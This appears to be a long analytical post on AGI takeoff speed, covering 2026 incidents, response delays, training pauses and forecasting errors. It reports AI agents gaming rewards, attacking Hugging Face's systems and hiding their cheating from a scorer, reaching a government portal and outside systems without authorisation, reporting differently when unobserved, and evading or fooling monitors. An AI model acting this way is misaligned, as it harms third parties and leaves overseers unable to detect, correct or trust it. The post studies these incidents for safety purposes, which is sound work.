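*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* reconstructs the reasoning behind OpenAI's strategy, though neither of its two writers fully accepts that reasoning. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking.) It argues that developers will probably have to use each generation of AI to align the next, for example GPT-5 to align GPT-6. This should work better when the two generations are close in ability, so continuity helps even if progress is fast. The plan assumes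 that judging alignment research is much easier than doing it. One reader doubted that people could measure an AI system's abilities once it was smarter than they were.

The writers also think time becomes more valuable once powerful systems exist, because researchers can experiment on them and governments tend to regulate in response to events. One reader guessed that a pause now might gain six months but lose three later, since other progress would continue in the meantime. Another thought time during takeoff was worth ten times as much to alignment research as time before it. If both are right, the pause gains six months and loses the equivalent of 30. If later months were worth only twice as much, the gain and loss would be equal. These figures are guesses, and the later months are valuable only if researchers have time to use what they learn.

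### Repairs within and between models

Developers have already caught some problems early enough to undo them. In February 2026, partway through training Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic noticed that the model was learning to game its rewards. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company threw away three days of training, went back to an earlier checkpoint and changed the training tasks before continuing. It could do this because the behavior appeared during the run and an unaffected checkpoint existed.

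OpenAI reports that it fixed a problem between one model and the next. In July, its agents attacked another company's systems during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI then built tests that tempted a model to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving its task. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in July, tried to do so in 56% of the tests, while the more capable Astra never did. Anthropic's improvement was less complete. When it simulated one of its own incidents, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

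Both results support the claim that a more capable model can also behave better. But the companies designed the tests after the incidents, so the tests measure how well developers can fix a problem they already know about. Astra also drew on alignment work that began long before July, so its results don't show that OpenAI can fix such a problem in six weeks.

A model preparing a treacherous turn would also pass these tests, and developers would mistake its restraint for a successful repair. Anthropic found no sign of such a plan in its incidents. But Mythos 5 was more likely to acknowledge possible harm when the researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answers, which shows that what a model reports about itself can depend on who it expects to read it.

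Current models can help with the checking. Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' work for unauthorised internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged. At five minutes each, one person would need about 383 working years to review them. But the checker can make the same mistakes as the model it checks. When Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning after the fact, the monitor missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that the real internet was a simulation.

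### How gradual progress could still get out of control

In the threat model of Krakovna and her co-authors, people fail to intervene because they either don't notice the change in time or can't fix the problem once they do. Both failures can happen without a sudden jump in capabilities. One of the co-authors later observed that in a more widely shared account of AI risk, capabilities also generalise far and people also fail to intervene, but the capabilities don't have to arrive suddenly.

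Anthropic's experience includes a small example of each. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to outside systems during a test. Anthropic found out only in August, while gathering records for METR to examine. By then the company had moved on to much newer models, so finding the problem in the old one no longer gave advance warning.

In the spring, Anthropic knew that some of its reinforcement learning tasks had flaws that rewarded cheating, but it was producing tasks faster than it could check them. In April it stopped all changes to those tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for repair. The pause worked because staff knew what a faulty task looked like. Anthropic later investigated the biased reasoning in the Mythos 5 incident and could not identify a single cause, although newer models show less of this reasoning.

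Max H's *Gradual takeoff, fast failure*, written soon after GPT-4 came out, describes how a disaster could happen while capabilities rise smoothly and predictably. He thought a change on "human timescales" by then probably meant one lasting months or even weeks.

In one of his scenarios, a company sells access to a capable and well-understood model. A programmer connects it to powerful tools and gives it a difficult task. The system does useful work, so the programmer gives it more tools, computing power and time. Eventually it does something dangerous. This can happen even if the system doesn't deceive anyone or want power, much as ordinary software can be dangerous when it has a bug and controls something important.

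In another scenario, a laboratory releases separate programs for predicting how the world will change, scoring possible outcomes and choosing actions. Each is harmless by itself. Someone then writes a short program that joins them into a planner, which can do things that even the best-equipped people can't.

At first, the person running such a system could stop it with two keystrokes. Max H doubts that everyone would stop it, because people who build these systems mostly like to let them run and see what happens. He also expects capabilities to advance too quickly for alignment research or regulation to prevent this.

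His scenarios suggest that developers who test a model without tools could see smooth, modest progress while the systems people build with it improve much faster. Suppose a new model halves the error rate per step and better tools halve it again. By the simple formula for step accuracy, the system can complete tasks four times as long, but a developer who tests the model without the tools sees only a doubling.

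The incidents of 2026 partly fit this picture. Anthropic's models stayed focused on their assigned exercises, and OpenAI (2026) gave a similar account of its own agents in July. None was a catastrophe. Hugging Face stopped the July attack, and Anthropic found its own incidents only by searching records afterwards. But Max H's comparison with a software bug is too simple for the July attack, in which the agents worked together and tried to hide their cheating from the test's scoring system.

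### How long people took to respond in 2026

The July attack was on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), the main activity began on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a worried customer. An internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI to trace the attack to its own agents on 20 July, and it said so publicly on 21 July.

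OpenAI therefore took nine days from the start of the peak to find out what its agents had done. Hugging Face was faster, ending the attack two days after detecting it, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. OpenAI later admitted that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

In the Australian case, OpenAI took much longer. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the dates from government emails. On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained unauthorised access to a government statistics portal. OpenAI identified the access in mid-August, during a review of past activity prompted by the Hugging Face attack, as IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) confirms. OpenAI emailed the agency on 10 September, 83 days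 after the access. It used an address for security tips from the public, and the agency's staff read the message almost 36 hours later. The Prime Minister's office heard about it another week later.

Much of that delay had nothing to do with the difficulty of understanding AI. OpenAI had documented the incident by 12 August and then took 29 days to send the email. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and said it should have handled its response better. A named contact and a reporting deadline could shorten such a delay by weeks.

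The table compares these delays with three possible lengths for the transition. A figure above 100% means that the transition would have ended first.

| Event in 2026 | Time taken | Share of 8 weeks | Share of 6 months | Share of 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI traces the Hugging Face attack, counted from 11 July | 9 days | 16% | 5% | 1% |
| OpenAI's training pause in September | 11 days | 20% | 6% | 2% |
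| OpenAI's training pause in the summer | 14 days | 25% | 8% | 2% |
| From 11 July to the restart of OpenAI's largest training run | 48 days | 86% | 26% | 7% |
| METR's investigation of Anthropic's incidents, as first agreed | 8 weeks | 100% | 31% | 8% |
| From access to the Australian portal to OpenAI's email | 83 days | 148% | 45% | 11% |
| Anthropic finds its January incident | about 7 months | about 380% | about 117% | about 29% |

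### Eight weeks, six months or two years

Suppose the 50% time horizon grows exponentially from 16 hours to a working month of 167 hours over eight weeks. It would reach about 23 hours after nine days, the time OpenAI needed to trace the July attack. It would reach about 154 hours after 54 days, the time between the Australian incident and OpenAI's internal record of it. That is two days before the transition ends.

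Developers could still run many tests in eight weeks. Even a task that takes a person a month would take a fast agent only a day or two, and testers could run hundreds of copies at once. But they would have much less time to understand the results. OpenAI published its technical report on the July attack 37 days after tracing it. Eight weeks would allow about one full round of finding a problem, pausing, making repairs and restarting, if the round took as long as it did that summer. A company could decide to stop, but a government would have to rely on powers it already had. If the government received news as late as Australia did, it would learn of the transition only after it was over.

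A six-month transition would allow three such rounds. Outside investigators could report after the first two months, and developers could apply the findings to the next model. But the horizon would grow from 16 to about 46 hours during an 83-day reporting delay, so officials would be discussing a system much weaker than the latest one. They could perhaps agree on emergency measures or require companies to report incidents, but a new law would probably come too late. The Australian government planned to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027, at least six months after the June incident.

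In two years, developers could complete about 15 rounds and try alignment methods that didn't exist at the start. Governments could pass laws and see whether companies followed them. CeSIA gives the example of jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to break its rules. Developers can fix these from one version to the next, as long as no version becomes too powerful to modify safely before the fix is ready. Having two years would make it much easier to keep fixing problems this way, but it would not help with a problem that nobody looked for.

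These response times can improve. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets a target of raising an alert within 30 minutes after the company's monitoring system surfaces worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are then expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. If the system works, OpenAI could respond within about an hour, which is fast enough for any of the three transitions.

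The target assumes that the monitors see the activity. In October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported a weakness that could have let OpenAI's agents keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this. Faster alerts also don't explain why a model misbehaved, so staff can stop an agent within an hour and still need weeks to work out how to retrain it.

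### Whether developers can stop the clock

All these comparisons assume that the transition continues while people respond, but developers can pause it. A company that stops for two weeks during an eight-week transition has ten weeks in total to respond. In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic showed they were willing to stop some of their training.

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, and held back its largest run until 28 August. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company also moved resources to safety. Anthropic paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning tasks for several weeks, and Nolan (2026) noted that it was the second of the leading laboratories to reveal a training pause. OpenAI paused training again in September after a research model gained limited internet access without permission.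 The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems, fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October.

This is good evidence that competition doesn't make pausing impossible. Anthropic paused even though it had already weakened its formal promise to do so. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic had once committed to stop training powerful models if their capabilities exceeded its ability to control them, and rolled that commitment back in February.

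But a developer can respond only to a problem it has found. OpenAI's summer pause followed an attack that the victim had already made public, and OpenAI's disclosure then prompted Anthropic to search its own records. OpenAI could have treated the access to the Australian portal as a warning, since it came more than three weeks before the Hugging Face attack peaked, but OpenAI didn't know about it until August.

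Incentives matter more as a pause gets longer. OpenAI said its new security standards had brought great cost and delays to its research, and it estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the computation needed to run the monitored models. Both companies knew what they had to fix, stopped only part of their work, and restarted much of it once they had secured their systems and extended their monitoring. If a company discovered that its alignment method no longer worked and nobody knew how to replace it, the company wouldn't know what to fix or when it could restart.

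Rivals make this harder, because a two-week pause gives up the whole lead over a competitor who is two weeks behind. Anthropic distinguishes between a slowdown at one company, which that company can decide on alone, and a slowdown across the industry, which needs coordination between companies and governments. It called for a lawful and verifiable way to slow the industry as soon as possible. The post on short timelines argues that such coordination is easiest while there are only a few leading companies, all of which were Western when the post appeared. It also warns that a long pause could let unused computing power build up, making progress less smooth when training resumes.

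One of their readers objected that nobody can choose a slow takeoff, since its speed depends mostly on the technology. The pauses of 2026 show that companies have some control, but so far only over weeks. An extra two weeks would make little difference in a two-year transition and would be most valuable in an eight-week one, where the developer would also have the least time to discover that it needed to stop.

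## Why might rapid gains be underestimated?

Developers and governments can respond to a fast transition only if they notice it. They could miss it because a test understates what a model can do, or because they measure one model accurately but underestimate the next. Both have happened. Most experts have underestimated how well models would score on tests, though the boldest forecasters have predicted autonomous AI too early.

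### Tests that run out of hard tasks

A test can't distinguish between two models that both solve nearly everything on it. The Decoder points out that only five of METR's 228 tasks run 16 hours or longer. Suppose two models have 50% time horizons of 40 and 160 hours. On METR's curve with a *β* of 0.6, they would solve an average of 3.2 and 4.0 of five 16-hour tasks, so a fourfold difference in horizon would produce less than one extra solved task.

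In January 2026, METR tried to stay ahead of the models by raising the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. By May, even those were too few to measure the best model reliably.

Short tests might get around this problem. In *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, Brown, Du Toit and colleagues built simple tests of persistence, dexterity and adaptability. Scores on one adaptability test correlated at 0.95 with scores on SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks. But the predictions had large error bars, and SWE-bench tasks are far shorter than a month-long project.

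Measurement errors near the top of a test can also make a model look too good. In its March analysis, METR changed Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. The hypothetical model was strictly better than the real one, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours. The 50% horizon fell because the real model's occasional failures on easy tasks had flattened the fitted curve and stretched it further to the right. Fitting other reasonable curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

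The human times are uncertain too. METR found that about 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of three of a task's true length. METR has therefore probably overestimated the length of many of the tasks that seem longest, which again inflates the 50% horizons of the best models.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found an error in the opposite direction. METR's task lengths leave out the people who failed, who would presumably have needed longer. Including the failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so METR's data are a better guide to how fast the horizon is growing than to how long it is. However, METR may have used stronger people on harder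 tasks, which could distort the doubling time. Outsiders can't check this without more data.

### Cheating, software and refusals

METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 to more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored cheating. Counting cheating runs as failures underestimates the model if it could have solved the tasks honestly, while counting them as successes overestimates it if it couldn't. Dropping those runs left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. The resulting estimate was 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 hours to 11,400 hours (more than five working years).

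Undetected cheating makes models look better than they are. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that METR found reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs first scored as successes on tasks longer than eight hours.

The software around a model can matter as much as the model. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments that a system has to work out for itself, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the test's standard software and 99.9% with a version adapted to OpenAI's models, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. The standard score is better for comparing Astra with its rivals, but anyone who saw only that score would have underestimated what the model can do with software that suits it.

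The size of this effect varies. When METR compared two general-purpose setups, time horizons differed only modestly between them, so developers can't assume that better software will always produce a large gain. A nearly perfect score on puzzles with fixed rules is also weak evidence of ability at open-ended work, as the test's organisers acknowledged.

Safety filters can also lower scores, because a model that refuses a task fails it. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) tested models on professional work in 11 fields, including chip design, finance and law, and the best model scored 12%. According to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, a Turkish report on the results, filters lowered the scores of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Without the three fields where the filters intervened, Astra rises from third place to first.

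Still, refusals don't explain most of the failures. Every model scored zero in law, and only one scored above zero in finance, where an agent may have to search thousands of files for what it needs. METR describes its tasks as much "cleaner" than most paid work, with clear instructions and an automatic check of the result. Its horizons therefore probably overstate what agents can do in many ordinary jobs, even if they understate what agents can do in software.

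### Models that outsiders haven't tested

Outsiders usually see a model's results well after its developer has begun using it. METR needs at least one or two weeks to run its tests and may publish much later. It also skips some models. Its list, last updated in May, had no time horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5.

The longer delay comes before release. The blogger gleech noted in a review of 2025 that a reasoning model that had won at international mathematics and programming contests stayed unreleased for about five months. Companies also save money by offering the public smaller or faster versions of their models. If the horizon doubles every four months, a five-month-old measurement understates the best model's horizon by a factor of about 2.4.

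Early access helps, but it is often brief. METR (2026) had ten business days to test Claude Opus 5.5 before its release, and used five tasks. METR later spent much longer investigating inside Anthropic, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the evidence Anthropic withheld from publication had several plausible interpretations. More access would reduce the delay, but the results might still be ambiguous.

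Experiments on people who use AI can also underestimate gains, because some people avoid working without it. METR's first trial found that models from early 2025 slowed experienced programmers down. In the follow-up, METR (2026) found signs of a speed-up but thought the true effect was probably larger than the data showed. Some programmers had refused to take part, or had kept certain jobs out of the study, because they expected AI to speed up that work and didn't want to do it without it.

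### Extending the recent past

People with accurate results can still underestimate future gains if they assume growth will be linear. Suppose the best horizon rises from 8 to 16 hours in four months. Someone who expects it to gain another eight hours every four months would forecast 40 hours after another year. If it keeps doubling, it will reach 128 hours, more than three times the forecast.

When METR compared possible trends for models released between 2019 and March 2025, steady doubling fitted much better than either a straight line or a hyperbolic curve, in which each doubling comes faster than the last. On that evidence, forecasts of constant gains would have been too low and forecasts of ever-faster doublings too high.

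People can also easily mistake a present weakness for a lasting one. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in March 2026, agents inside the company completed 13% of research tasks that take a person four to eight hours, and that in October they completed 35%. An employee could truthfully have said in both months that agents failed at most such tasks, even though the success rate nearly tripled between them.

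People's impressions of an agent also depend on which tasks they give it. In the same data, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing the software that serves finished models to users. Two researchers at the same company who use agents for different tasks could reasonably disagree about whether the agents are any good.

AI progressed even faster in mathematics. At the end of 2025, gleech described AI's contributions to research mathematics as new consequences of existing facts and techniques. Nine months later, OpenAI announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. gleech's description may have been fair at the time, but it would have been a poor basis for a forecast.

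Some weaknesses do not disappear this quickly. In METR's November tests, models still designed poor evaluations, and no one knows how long that will last. A low score on a new benchmark is weak evidence either way, because its makers want a test that is hard for current models.

### Worry that people could have foreseen

In 2023 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith described a related error in *Predictable updating about AI risk*. He noticed that an impressive new model tends to make people much more worried about an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI. This makes sense if the model surprised them, but people who expected it to be that good already had the information and should have been worried before.

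He gives the example of someone who is 80% confident that GPT-6 will be "scary smart". If it is, this person would put the chance of catastrophe at 50%, and if it isn't, at 10%. Their estimate today should therefore be

0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%

But GPT-6 is still abstract to them, so they may say 10%. Or they may try to imagine the frightening case and give it only a 20% chance, which brings their estimate to 18%. Then GPT-6 arrives, turns out just as they expected, and they raise their estimate to 50%.

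Carlsmith's argument allows people to predict which way their views will probably move. The person at 42% has an 80% chance of rising to 50% and a 20% chance of falling to 10%. Weighted by their probabilities, those outcomes average 42%, which is all that consistency requires. It follows that no one should give more than a one-in-*x* chance that their estimate will later be *x* times as high. Someone who puts the risk at 1% today should give at most a 10% chance of ever raising their estimate to 10%.

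He had made the mistake himself. In an earlier report he gave a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070 and a 65% chance that someone would develop the relevant kind of advanced AI by then. These imply a risk of about 8% if such AI is developed. When he pictured facing machines that outdo people in science, strategy and persuasion, he realised he would be far more worried than an 8% risk would warrant.

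Even a sceptic can reasonably become somewhat more worried over time. Carlsmith borrows an example from the researcher Katja Grace, in which someone in a boat thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead and a 10% chance that any waterfall is big enough to kill them. Their risk of dying is 8%. If they pass the point where a sign would have ruled out a waterfall, and there is no sign, the risk rises to 10%. They could anticipate this increase, but they could not justify a jump to 50%.

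The argument assumes that the later judgement is better, which isn't always true. A person with a phobia of flying shouldn't raise their estimate of a crash today because they know they will panic on board. Carlsmith accepts this, but he generally trusts his future self about AI because that self will have more evidence. The rule also applies to pessimists, so someone who is 99.99% sure of catastrophe should think there is less than a 1% chance that their confidence will ever fall to 99%.

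Many people shortened their forecasts after METR reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. Mowshowitz argued in *Quickly, There's No Time* that they should have done so months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing much the same thing.

By Carlsmith's standard, the charge is fair only against people who had expected that result. Mowshowitz noted that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. They had been wrong about how fast AI was improving, so they had good reason to change their minds. Mowshowitz also thought some people were overreacting by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome.

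### How forecasts turned out

The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts, has two forecasts for 2026 that look too low. Its median expert expected the best model to score 14% on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, but GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of its problems. The median expert also expected the best 80% horizon to be 3.4 hours at the end of the year. The best horizon had reached 3.1 hours by 8 May, so the forecast could be right only if progress nearly stopped for the rest of the year.

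*AI 2027* instead overestimated some gains. This 2025 scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, describes how AI could take over AI research within a few years. When GPT-5 came out that August, commenters on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) compared it with the scenario's forecasts. The leading SWE-bench score was 75%, while *AI 2027* had expected 85% by the end of the month. The scenario's fastest projection also put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of 2025, but Claude Opus 4.5 reached 27 minutes.

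| Forecast | Expected | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median expert, LiveCodeBench Pro Hard | 14% in 2026 | 33% on one problem set | Too low |
| Expert panel, best 80% horizon | 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 | 3 hours 6 minutes by 8 May | Almost certainly too low |
| Researchers' forecast, horizon without written reasoning | 7 minutes by 2028 | Probably 15 to 40 minutes in 2026 | Too low |
| *AI 2027*, SWE-bench | 85% in August 2025 | 75% | Too high |
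| *AI 2027*, best 80% horizon | 4 hours at the end of 2025 | 27 minutes | Too high |

The scenario's last error was ninefold, but it was much smaller when measured in time. If the horizon kept doubling every four months after May 2026, it would have reached four hours around the end of June, six months late. This comparison is rough because METR had changed its tasks in between. Likewise, an expert forecast that is too low by half may be only four months behind.

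*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, 2026), from the group that wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, found that events had moved at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, a development placed 12 months into the story would take about 18 months. But the update also reported that AI had improved at programming faster than the group expected over the previous three to five months. Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that can replace all of a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. By November, Mowshowitz considered the research speed-up at Anthropic to be several months ahead of *AI 2027*.

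Median forecast dates for general AI on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, have also moved later at times. Participants came to think their earlier dates were too soon, but the forecasting questions are still open, so we don't yet know whether they were.

Practical agents have often fallen short of people's hopes. Anthropic's first shopkeeping agent lost money. Gleech judged that the promised "Year of Agents" in 2025 had arrived for programming and searching the web, but not for much else. The programmers in METR's first trial misjudged how much AI was helping them, which suggests that even skilled users' impressions of AI are unreliable.

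### Which way the errors lean

The typical expert has tended to underestimate scores on tasks that a computer can check, where reinforcement learning works best, at least in forecasts about a year ahead. But people who built detailed scenarios of a fast takeoff have overestimated these scores. For real work that can't be checked quickly, overestimates are more common, and Naam's comparison of METR's trend with internal company data suggests that they can be very large.

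These forecasts are limited evidence because they cover only a couple of years, and a single fast year could make several of them look too low at once. Nobody has a record of forecasting how long planning and execution take to emerge, because they have emerged at most once.

Of these errors, only delay in measurement always hides recent progress, and it would hide more in a fast transition. When the time horizon doubles every four months, it rises by about 8% during a two-week evaluation. Going from 16 hours to a working month in eight weeks would require a doubling every 17 days, and at that pace the horizon would rise by about 77% in the same two weeks. If a company kept a model internal for five months, the whole transition could happen before outsiders tested the model.
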